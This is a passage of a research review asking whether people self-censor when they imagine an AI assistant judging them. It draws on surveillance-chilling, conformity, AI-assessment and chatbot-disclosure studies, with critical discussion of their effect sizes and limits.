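| Outcome | Effect of a tracking article on the same person |
|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing an opinion (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.17 points lower |
| Willingness to search for information | Odds 13% lower |
| Willingness to disclose personal information | Odds 23% lower |

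All three differences were small, but larger than chance would readily produce. The drop in comfort with sharing opinions corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.13, estimated from how much the answers varied. It was smaller than the general rise in comfort over the six weeks, which was about 0.23 points. People may have become used to the questions, but there is no sign here that they grew more cautious about sharing opinions as the articles continued.

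This experiment adds little evidence on whether chilling effects persist. People who happened to receive more tracking articles were somewhat less willing to search for information, but they weren't reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing personal facts. The comparison was weak because nearly everyone received many tracking articles. Festic and colleagues interpret chilling effects mainly as reactions to a person's immediate situation. They also report rare cases of "warming", where people became more willing to speak, perhaps because they resented a threat to their freedom.

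It is also unclear how the articles affected people's comfort with sharing opinions. They raised the sense of being under surveillance by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a much smaller effect than the one on comfort, so something else in them may have contributed. The article about period-tracking apps gave readers a reason to be afraid and also told them what other women were doing, so both deterrence and conformity could explain a drop in comfort. Participants also rated their comfort with sharing an opinion without having to publish one. In follow-up focus groups with 33 of them, some said they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university running it.

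Some studies have found little or no chilling effect where the deterrence account predicts one. Maaß and colleagues (2024), covered in Festic and colleagues' literature review, analyzed more than seven million comments on the Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets before and after a law against online hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but the study found no sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong about its national security law, which carries severe penalties. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy, and they were more politically active. Users of a chatbot that disapproves of bluntness face a much smaller threat, so presumably they can also find ways to keep talking.

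### Conformity without threats

Experiments on ordinary conformity are closer to the student's situation in one respect, because the people applying the pressure could do little to anyone. Muzafer Sherif (1936) put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light only seemed to move, so there was no right answer. People who judged alone gave varied estimates, but when they judged aloud in groups of three, each group converged on its own figure. They kept to that figure when they later judged alone. Rohrer and colleagues (1954) found that a group's figure could still influence people's estimates a year later.

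This is better evidence of carry-over than anything in the surveillance studies, because the group had gone and nobody was going to check. However, people had nothing else to base their judgment on. Penney rightly takes this as evidence that people absorb norms when they are uncertain. Someone who asks an assistant how cautious a reference letter should sound is in a similar position and might well follow the answer for years, but she wouldn't be suppressing a view, because she had none to begin with.

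In experiments published in 1956, Solomon Asch tested how people respond to group pressure when the right answer is obvious. Each of 123 male students sat with a group of other students who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a line on another card. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. Participants gave that wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, while people judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group.

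The group's size and unity strongly affected how often participants conformed. With only one person giving wrong answers, participants went along less than 4% of the time. This rose to 13.6% with two and nearly 32% with three. If one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell to about a quarter of its usual level. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants and found 33% conformity, or 25% when people earned money for correct answers. They also replaced the lines with political statements and found 38% conformity, which suggests that Asch's result applies to opinions as well.

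An assistant is a single voice, and a single voice had hardly any effect in Asch's experiments. It may have more influence if the user thinks it represents what most people believe, an assumption that Penney's theory also requires. But most people who use an assistant also hear from friends, colleagues and newspapers, and any of these might disagree with it and relieve the pressure to conform. People who discuss their ideas mainly with a chatbot don't have that protection.

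When Asch interviewed his participants, some said they had decided that the group must be right. Others said they knew it was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) called these motives informational and normative influence, and designed a version of the task to separate them. Some participants sat face to face with the group, while others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, believing that nobody could tell who had given which answer. Anonymity reduced conformity but did not remove it. The remaining conformity was probably informational, since it is hard to attribute to a wish for approval. People conformed considerably more when Deutsch and Gerard offered a prize to the groups with the fewest errors, which gave members a reason to care about letting the others down.

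A private draft is more anonymous than the button people pressed behind a partition in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. If their result applies to drafts, the desire for approval should be weakest there, and any influence the assistant still has should come mainly from the writer's belief that it knows something. That would be fairly benign, because people would drop arguments they still think are sound less often in private than in company. The experiment doesn't rule out that they would sometimes do so in private, because Deutsch and Gerard didn't ask anyone to imagine an audience.

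They also found that people conformed much less if they had written down their own answer before hearing the group's. Writing the answer on a child's erasable pad and then wiping it clean also reduced conformity, but by less. The result resembles Tetlock's finding that people who had already stated an opinion didn't shift it towards their listener's. It implies that it matters whether someone thinks of the assistant before or after writing down their ideas. The student might have been more willing to defend her paragraph if she had finished it before thinking of the chatbot.

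### When people think they are in the minority

Researchers have also studied when people keep unpopular political opinions to themselves. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann (1974) argued that people fear isolation and constantly watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are in the minority say less, which makes their opinion seem rarer than it is and silences more of the people who hold it. She called this the spiral of silence.

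Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a modest average correlation, about 0.10, between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2 and accounts for around 1% of the differences in people's willingness to speak. The correlation was larger when people discussed an issue that affected them personally with family, friends or neighbours. Most of the studies asked people what they would do in an imagined situation, and people do not always act as they predict.

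The setting can matter more than this average suggests. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,801 American adults (Hampton et al., 2014), 86% were willing to discuss the Snowden revelations in person, but only 42% of Facebook or Twitter users were willing to post about them on those sites. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) reports preregistered online experiments that asked Americans for their views on gender and race. Participants with progressive views were more willing to have their answers published. People also expressed less conservative views when they knew their answers might be published. They were adjusting what they said, as Penney would expect, but they may also have feared a backlash, as Schauer would expect. Because the answers could actually be published, the experiments test whether people hold back from an audience that might read what they say.

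An assistant could contribute to a spiral of silence only if users treated it as a guide to public opinion. This is plausible, since people do ask chatbots what is controversial or what most people think. If an assistant attached a warning to every mention of closing libraries, a student might overestimate how many people would object. She would still be afraid of those people's reaction rather than the assistant's. If many people would in fact object, the warnings would have given her an accurate impression, and her silence would come from the ordinary fear of public disapproval.

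### Whether a machine can apply the pressure

The most direct test of conformity to machines used robots in place of Asch's students. Vollmer and colleagues (2018) had adults compare the lengths of lines alone, with three human accomplices, or with three small humanoid robots. The adults conformed to the people but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. They were right 87% of the time when alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

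The adults' resistance counts against the idea that machines exert normative pressure on adults, but it may not extend to assistants. The robots were toy-like and had no reputation for judging lengths, and the participants could see the right answer for themselves. When Salomons and colleagues (2018) gave adults a game with ambiguous answers, people often switched to the answer that three robots had agreed on. They did so less after seeing the robots get answers wrong. This suggests informational influence, because someone who wanted the robots' approval would have had no reason to conform less when the robots made mistakes.

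Much of the recent research on conformity and language models concerns the models themselves. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines whether a model changes its answer when other models disagree with it, which has no bearing on whether people do. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant because it reports an experiment in which people discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. Those who talked to several agents reported more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. The content of the conversation was the same in both conditions, so the apparent number of speakers must have made the difference, as it did in Asch's experiments.

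That result is the best reason to think that a language model can exert some social pressure on adults. It concerns groups of agents, though, and most people consult one assistant at a time. The participants were also responding to agents that were present and disagreeing with them. None of these experiments tested whether people, writing alone later, still avoided what the machines had disagreed with.

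## What people change when they know an AI will judge them

An AI system that screens applications can keep someone from getting a job or a college place, whereas the robots in Vollmer's line-judging experiment could only disagree with people. Applicants therefore have a practical reason to guess what the system will rate highly. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse named the AI assessment effect in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). The paper reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, that test whether people make such guesses and adjust what they present to the AI.

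In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. They didn't describe the task, so that nothing about it would suggest a better approach. On seven-point scales, people expecting an AI agreed more with analytical statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (6.00, against 5.59 for people expecting a human) and less with intuitive ones such as "I would go by what felt good to me" (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences have a *d* of a little over 0.4. The two scales were separate, so people could have claimed to be more analytical without also claiming to be less intuitive, but on average they claimed both.

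Participants who expected an AI judge believed more strongly that it valued analytical qualities over intuitive ones, with an average rating of 5.79, compared with 4.19 for other participants. Statistically, this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference in how analytical participants said they were. This only suggests that the belief changed how they described themselves, because they answered both sets of questions in the same sitting. Someone who had just described herself as logical might then have assumed the judge valued logic.

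The effect appeared again, with a *d* of 0.30, among 1,166 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. It was stronger among younger people. Knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it and daily use of it made no reliable difference. The result for daily use fits poorly with the conjecture, which assumes that frequent users learn an assistant's preferences by experience. These participants seem to have relied on a common idea of machines as logical and unfeeling, which people can hold without having used a chatbot. The effect may have been stronger among people who fear negative judgments, as we would expect if a wish for approval caused it, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

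### How people describe themselves without a judge

A further study added people who described themselves without being told they would be assessed. Among the 1,138 participants who completed it, the average analytical score was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. The average rose for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. The score with no assessor is only an approximate baseline, since people filling in a survey for researchers may still want to make a good impression. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but failed with a human one.

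At least four days later, everyone described themselves again, this time for either an AI or a human. People who switched from an AI judge to a human one described themselves as less analytical the second time, and they changed about as much as people who switched in the opposite direction. So describing themselves to an AI once had no obvious lasting effect. However, the new judge might have hidden such an effect, and no group went from an AI judge to no judge, which would have tested for one.

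The result closest to the conjecture comes from the same study. People expecting an AI to judge them described themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks than people expecting a human did, and said they put in less effort and gave less weight to ethical and social considerations. Someone who plays down her creativity for a judge might also hold back an odd idea. But Goergen and colleagues included these measures only for exploration, and an applicant who calls herself cautious on a form can still write something reckless. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, an article for managers about this research, lists creativity with intuition among the qualities that candidates consistently played down, although only this study provides the evidence on creativity, compared with many for intuition.

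### When people question what the AI wants

People had nothing at stake when they rated themselves, so the researchers also had 1,789 people compete for real places in a pool of research participants. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the attributes described them. The score was the sum of the analytical attributes' ranks, from 10 if they took the top four places to 26 if they took the bottom four, with 18 meaning an even balance. The median was 18 when a "qualified person" would judge the ranking and 16 when a "qualified algorithm" would, a small effect (*d* of roughly 0.2). In a pilot with 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job, people also described themselves as more analytical for an AI, although the researchers could not assign them fully at random.

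Goergen and colleagues then used the ranking task to test whether the belief about AI causes the shift. They asked some of 2,321 participants to write down reasons they might be wrong about what an algorithm is good at when it assesses people. Without this exercise, the median score was 18 for an algorithm and 20 for a human, where lower scores meant more analytical. With it, the median for an algorithm rose to 20. In a second experiment, with 2,370 people, the exercise was to write down a reason why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Participants who did this presented themselves as less analytical for the algorithm (21) than other people did for a human (20), reversing the effect.

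These two experiments are the best evidence that people's guess about an AI's taste affects what they show it, though they don't test whether AI assessors really favour analytical people. In the first, 196 people dropped out of the group with the writing exercise, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, and the second had a similar imbalance. Those who stayed may have been more open to changing their minds. The comparison groups did no writing, so writing about a machine's grasp of emotion may have affected the rankings simply by putting emotion on people's minds. In a separate trial, the first exercise lowered the belief that AI favours analytical people only about halfway to the level for a human judge, yet in the main experiment people's rankings shifted all the way to the human-judge level.

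Even so, a few minutes of writing undid the adjustment. If people had internalized an assistant as an audience over months, a reminder that its tastes might differ from what they assumed would presumably have less effect.

### Fewer ideas for an AI monitor

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) counted the ideas people produced, which self-ratings of creativity don't measure. They put 157 students into groups on Zoom and asked them to invent themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI monitored and evaluated them. The AI was really a Zoom account called "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group was told it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for one part of the park. Students with the AI monitor listed 6.07 attractions on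 average, compared with 8.37 for students with the human monitor (*d* of about 0.5).

The research assistant had spoken to the students, while the AI's criticism arrived as text. To remove that difference, Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people, and this time both monitors appeared as names on the screen and sent written messages. The gap shrank but remained, at 6.18 ideas against 7.74.

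People produced less when an AI was watching, but this only seems to fit the conjecture. The monitor's message was a request for more ideas, so a student eager for the monitor's approval would have listed as many as she could.

Schlund and Zitek had expected that people who felt controlled would resist by not cooperating. Students with the AI monitor reported less autonomy, and in the first experiment 31% of them criticized the monitoring, compared with 7% of the others. In the second experiment, lost autonomy helped to explain the criticism but not why they listed fewer ideas, since students who felt more controlled listed about as many as those who felt less controlled. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may have made people uneasy or broken their concentration. One student complained that it "went off" while people were trying to think.

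Every student had a monitor, so the results don't show whether the AI discouraged students or the human encouraged them. All the students had also just heard that they were doing badly. The difference between AI and human monitoring might be smaller after praise, which is what a sycophantic assistant usually offers. Amabile found that people made less creative collages when they expected to be judged, but every student here expected a judge, and the experiments counted ideas without rating their originality.

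The purpose of the monitoring also seems to matter. In a separate study, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales for a company that analyzed some of their calls. When the company did this to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy with an algorithm than with a human analyst (2.49 against 2.85 on a seven-point scale). When the purpose was to give them feedback for their own development, they expected more autonomy, and the scores for the algorithm (3.18) and the human (3.03) did not differ reliably. Nobody in this study had to produce ideas, so it can't show that people would produce more of them if the monitoring were meant to help them develop. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to comment on her draft usually wants this kind of feedback. Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people had ever asked an AI for help.

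An AI judge can even make people more original. In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* (2025), de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues had AI models evaluate people's ideas while they worked, in an online experiment with 554 people and at a year-long museum exhibit with 36,198. The feedback made both participants' solutions to real-world problems and their sketches more original. Part of the gain came from changes in how participants judged the originality of their own work. If they kept those standards after the feedback stopped, they would have internalized standards from the AI that encourage unusual ideas.

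### Longer captions for ChatGPT

In November 2024, for *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 people in the United States each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes. The researchers told about half of them that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Everyone knew that a good caption had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that the best 30% of captions for each picture would earn a dollar each. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, whichever judge its writer had expected.

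| Average per caption | Writer expected ChatGPT | Writer expected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Writing time in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Share with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade (0 to 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' grade (0 to 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions that people had written for a human, while the graduate students slightly preferred captions written for ChatGPT. Length explains much of this difference. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, and the graduate students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the added length should have been worth about 0.22 points. These captions scored only 0.10 points higher, which makes them roughly 0.12 points worse than captions of the same length written for a human. ChatGPT rewarded length only half as much, and its grades also imply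 that the captions written for it were worse at equal length. Across their sets of grades, Almog and colleagues estimate the loss in quality at 12 to 21% of a standard deviation.

That effect is small, and the comparison behind it is imperfect because the expected judge also affected how much people wrote. At 250 characters, the comparison is between a typical writer from the ChatGPT group and an unusually wordy one from the other group.

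The researchers treated pasting as the main sign that someone had used an outside tool, such as a chatbot. Pasting was twice as common among people who expected ChatGPT to judge them, but 26 of the 208 participants accounted for more than 70% of the captions with pasted text. Each of those 26 pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. Pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions with pasted text tended to get higher grades. It is also closer to delegation than to pre-censoring.

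The website also counted the characters people erased, and the expected judge made no difference to that number. Erasures can reveal second thoughts, but they are a poor measure of pre-censoring. If the student with the library paper had been typing, the count would have included the paragraph she deleted, but not if she had thought of it and typed something milder from the start. The count also mixes deleted ideas with corrected typos. And a picture of a vendor squeezing oranges gives people little to censor, so the result is almost no evidence of what they would do with an unpopular opinion.

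### Why the results differ

Participants in these experiments responded to an AI judge quite differently. Goergen and colleagues' applicants gave it what they thought it would rate highly, Schlund and Zitek's students gave it less of what it had asked for, and Almog and colleagues' writers gave it more text of slightly lower quality for its length. The incentives may explain some of this. A place in the research pool, or a dollar for a caption, depended on the judge's evaluation. The students received course credit or a gift card whatever they wrote, so they lost nothing by ignoring the monitor, and they had just heard criticism. This explanation is a guess, because none of the experiments varied both the reward and the criticism.

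People may also try less hard for a machine. That would fit the applicants who claimed to put in less effort for an AI and the students' shorter lists. It would also fit the captions, because padding takes little effort, although people who wrote their own captions spent about as long on them for either judge. Almog and colleagues asked people how happy a high score from the judge made them, apart from the money, and the average answer was 4.09 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 4.41 for a human. On this explanation, people produce duller work for an AI because they care less about its approval, whereas the conjecture holds only if they do care. But 4.09 is still a high score, so they evidently cared somewhat about ChatGPT's approval.

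### Putting on a trait and taking it on

An applicant who calls herself analytical for an AI may know she is putting on a show, which is strategic self-presentation. It becomes internalization if she comes to see herself that way, or starts to distrust her intuition, and continues to do so when there is nobody to impress. De Bellis conflates the two in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) when he says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see". His experiments show that people describe themselves to an AI in the terms they think it favours, but none of them tests whether those people changed.

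Playing a part can change how people see themselves. Gonzales and Hancock (2008) asked participants to present themselves as extroverted or introverted, either publicly online or in a private text document. Only those who did so publicly came to see themselves as having the trait. *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on this process. The process has limits. For example, PsyPost's *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* covers an experiment in which 228 students portrayed an extrovert or an introvert.

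It is unclear whether a conversation with an assistant counts as public. A user who keeps presenting herself to an assistant as balanced and reasonable might come to see herself that way, but only if the assistant feels like an audience rather than a notebook. The student's handwritten draft is like the private document, which did not change how people saw themselves. Identity shift could therefore explain how a habit starts in the chat window, but it gives no reason to expect one to start in drafts that nobody else will read.

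There is better evidence that behavior people adopt for an AI can become a habit. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew their decisions would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves. They continued to do so when they played again knowing that no AI would learn from their choices.

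The behavior carried over, but the participants were trying to teach the AI, so it shows little about what people do to win an AI's approval. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports payouts of only $1 to $6 and cites Kool's view that participants may not have been considering the consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In that case, the AI would have made them less inhibited.

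### From announced judges to everyday assistants

Job applicants sometimes suspect that an AI is judging them even when nobody has said so. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games without being told whether a human or an algorithm would assess them. On average, they leaned towards thinking it would be an algorithm, and those who suspected this more strongly said they had adjusted their behavior more. The correlation was only 0.12, and people who are used to tailoring their behavior may also be quicker to suspect an algorithm. All the applicants also knew they were competing for a job, so they may have adjusted their behavior whoever they thought was judging them.

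A student drafting a paper at home has no strategic reason to impress an AI assistant, because she isn't competing for anything it can give. She has even less reason if it will never see her draft. Results about applicants would apply to her only if she valued the assistant's approval for its own sake, or had formed the habit of trying to please AIs when doing so was rewarded.

Most writers also have a human reader to think about. In Goergen and colleagues' last experiment, some of the 2,330 participants learned that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision. Their median ranking score was 19, compared with 18 for participants assessed only by an AI and 20 for those assessed only by a human. A teacher or manager who will read the finished work may similarly weaken an assistant's influence without removing it.

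The student crossed out her paragraph because she expected the assistant to call her one-sided, not because she believed that AI favours analysis. In it she argued from how few residents borrow books, and a judge that likes evidence and logic should have approved. If she had believed that AI favours analysis, she might have kept the paragraph and cut an anecdote about a kind librarian. None of these experiments tested whether people think an AI dislikes one-sided arguments.

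## Whether people are more or less guarded with a machine

Many people say they use chatbots because they don't expect disapproval, unlike the student, who expected a chatbot to disapprove of her paragraph. Mothers in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) had moved some of their questions from Facebook groups to chatbots, one of them because there was "No risk of judgmental comments". In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a paper on people with AI companions, an autistic participant felt safer telling some things to an AI because people judged them for oversharing. Another participant said, "I don't have to be on guard with it." If most users think of assistants this way, imagining one should make them bolder, and the conjecture is wrong about the direction of the effect.

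But these people had chosen to confide in a machine, and anyone who found chatbots judgmental would probably have stopped. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that people often hold back with conversational interfaces, partly because they feel judged. Experiments that assign people to a machine or a human avoid the self-selection problem.

### When people think nobody is listening

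Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. It asked where they were from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and it nodded and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what it said. Separately, they varied whether a computer or a person actually controlled it.

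Participants who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid of a negative evaluation (averaging 16.54 against 18.61). They also scored lower on impression management, the tendency to present oneself in a flattering way (56.29 against 59.76). The effect size (*d*), calculated from the test statistics, is a little under 0.4 for both. Whether the interviewer was actually automated made no difference to either score. In a journal article described in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the same team reported that an observer rated these participants as more willing to disclose personal information and that their faces showed more intense sadness.

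The analysis left out 85 of the 239 recruits, including everyone who answered wrongly when asked what had controlled the interviewer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A bigger problem for the conjecture is that people felt freer with a machine than with a human listener, whereas the student would otherwise have been alone. One participant who knew about the listeners said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." No group in this experiment answered the questions alone, for instance on a paper form, and Gratch and colleagues accept that a virtual interviewer may lead people to manage impressions more than a form would.

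They also mention a study in which patients' answers became more socially desirable over time with a virtual human, but less so with a text-based system. If that holds for today's assistants, people might become less guarded after months of typing to one and more guarded after months of talking to one with a face.

A more recent experiment had the opposite result. People told a chatbot more about themselves, and felt more emotionally supported, when researchers led them to believe it was a person (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). The two findings may be compatible, because the human in the earlier experiment was a hidden observer working a puppet, while the one in the later experiment was someone to talk to.

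### What people tell chatbots now

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and say what they expected from telling it to an AI or to a human. Participants expected the human to be more judgmental (*d* = 0.71) and were more willing to tell the AI (*d* = 0.36). Across three studies, between 63% and 76% chose the AI when the alternative was a stranger. Those who chose the human expected both to be equally non-judgmental, so not everyone sees the AI as the safer listener. An AI's perceived safety also seems to matter more to people who have something to be ashamed of. Vereckey, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes research in which people generally thought human advisers more competent than AI ones, but this advantage could disappear if they had something embarrassing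 to reveal.

In two of Shi and colleagues' studies, participants then talked for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner. They found human listeners much less judgmental than they had expected (*d* = 1.02), so part of the AI's appeal came from overestimating how harshly other people would judge them. Participants also found the AI less judgmental than expected (*d* = 0.50), so some of them had expected at least a little judgment from it.

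Short experiments can't show what happens as people get used to an assistant. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 300 people in the United States and four European countries requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of participants who disclosed personal information rose from between 60% and 70% early in the period to above 90% later, and the information became more varied. These results don't suggest that regular users become more guarded about themselves.

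Growing trust is one of several explanations. Participants increasingly asked about health, which is hard to discuss without giving personal details. More than half of the conversations about job searches or drafting emails also contained personal information, and a user who wants a usable cover letter has to supply her work history whether or not she feels at ease. To take part, people needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the data exclude anyone whom ChatGPT had put off early. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages, and its labels for personal information were right about 79% of the time in a sample they checked. Above all, a chat history can't show what someone thought of typing but didn't.

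Participants disclosed personal information in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT sounded human, for example by saying it was glad or sorry, and in 20% of other exchanges. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants likewise said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. This counts slightly against the view that people open up because they are talking to a machine, though ChatGPT may also sound sorry because someone has just told it something sad.

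### A chatbot in place of a doctor

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* found no sign that people talk more freely to a machine. Its 373 participants imagined a mental health consultation with a chatbot, a doctor online or a doctor in person. The conversation was the same in all three versions and ended with a question about whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't.

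| Imagined consultation | Feeling less constrained | Willingness to disclose | Belief that it was a machine (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.44 | 3.85 | 5.92 |
| Doctor online | 4.52 | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Doctor face to face | 4.76 | 4.78 | 3.10 |

The differences in how constrained people felt could easily be due to chance. People were clearly less willing to disclose to the chatbot than to a doctor in person (*d* = 0.59). The smaller gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could easily be due to chance, and it is hard to interpret anyway because people in the online group also tended to think they had dealt with a machine.

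Participants only imagined these situations, and none of them had to reveal anything. Women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) had actually asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and some preferred them to professionals. But these women had chosen to use chatbots, unlike the imagined patients. The question about seeing or hearing things may also have favoured the doctor, since someone with those symptoms has a good reason to want a listener who can treat them. Together, the experiments suggest that people are more open with a machine than with a stranger or a hidden observer, but less open with it than with a doctor they can see.

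### Who people are hiding from

Some users hold back because companies can store conversations, let staff review them or use them to train later models. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they doubted their own would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% their finances. They may have decided the help was worth the risk, or they may have left out the worst details, but the survey didn't ask whether they had.

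Each respondent also judged 30 hypothetical cases in which their ChatGPT conversations were shared with someone else. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had been asked for consent or the conversations had been anonymized, and anonymization also made them less worried. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a government agency made no reliable difference. People seem to be concerned about anyone seeing their conversations without permission. Anonymity protects users from people who might trace a message back to them, but it wouldn't help someone who cared what the assistant thought of the message, because the assistant would already have received it.

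Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students think aloud as they used a simulated version of ChatGPT. The students summarized emails and searched a housing contract, among other tasks, without knowing that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight showed no concern about privacy. In the second, a panel flagged names, addresses and social security numbers before the students sent a message, and eight students used the panel to disguise at least some of these details.

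The students mostly considered whether the chatbot needed a detail, how sensitive the detail was and how much trouble it would be to remove. One switched off the chatbot's memory and the use of his conversations for training, then stopped disguising details. He reasoned that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. Once he trusted the company, he had no further reservations about the chatbot. None of the reported reasons had to do with the chatbot's opinion, but the study gave the students little cause to think about it, because the researchers supplied the documents and a car lease contains nothing an assistant would disapprove of.

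Some precautions look more like wariness of the assistant itself. A few people in the interviews about empathy would only type to chatbots, because they thought talking aloud made it easier to get absorbed and reveal something by accident. But they were worried about saying too much to a sympathetic listener, which is nearly the opposite of fearing a critical one.

As in the surveillance experiments, this caution is a worry about what other people might see. If someone avoided the same ideas even in a notebook or with an assistant that deletes every message, fear of a leak could not explain it.

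### Telling a secret and defending an idea

None of these studies asked anyone to defend an unpopular opinion, and nearly all of their evidence is about secrets. Gratch and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, the medical chatbot experiment and the think-aloud study cover only the disclosure of personal facts or feelings. Tran and colleagues' survey is mainly about how companies and others should handle past conversations. Karnam and colleagues come slightly closer to ideas with one category, "personal views and feelings", which they found in 10.7% of exchanges, but it groups an opinion about immigration with grief for a parent.

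Telling a secret and putting forward an idea carry different risks. A person who tells a secret worries that the listener will think less of her or tell someone else, and a chatbot seems safer on both counts as long as she trusts the company. A person who puts forward an idea also risks hearing that it is wrong, and people often ask an assistant to tell them so. A student could tell a chatbot about her debts without embarrassment and still expect it to call her argument one-sided. Another user might enjoy arguing with it but keep his secrets to himself because he distrusts the company.

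Research on Reddit suggests that anonymity doesn't remove people's fear of disagreement. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) collected 439 survey responses from members of 12 Reddit communities. People were less likely to share a view when they thought they were in the minority, even though Reddit lets them post without using their names. Their readers were human, so the study doesn't show whether people also fear disagreement from a machine.

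People can also reveal more to a chatbot while taking more care over how they look. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI interviewers, cites a study by Rhim and colleagues in which survey respondents disclosed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. Counting only personal details would have missed the second effect, so it is risky to infer from the donated ChatGPT histories that people have stopped managing the impression they make.

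Some of the little direct evidence about ideas counts against the conjecture. In written answers to a survey for Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one person reported talking to AI about political beliefs that "might be too controversial to share with others". Another wrote, "I use terrible language and express horrible ideas to AI". People like these use an assistant to try out thoughts they would otherwise suppress. The answers can't show how common this is.

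In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people about why they had posted toxic comments online. Many participants enjoyed the conversations, and the researchers thought they might have been more open than with a human. But conversations often failed because participants found the bots condescending, and the researchers concluded that bots have difficulty reminding people of social norms without making them defensive. So people can feel judged by a machine, at least when discussing their own conduct or opinions. The participants were an unusual group, though, and someone who resents a lecture may argue back instead of keeping quiet.

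Contested subjects also come up rarely in ordinary use. In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Only 19% of the ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey said they often discussed politics with it. Most users have therefore had few chances to see how an assistant responds to an argument like the student's. If they expect a reprimand, they may be generalizing from how it handled other subjects.

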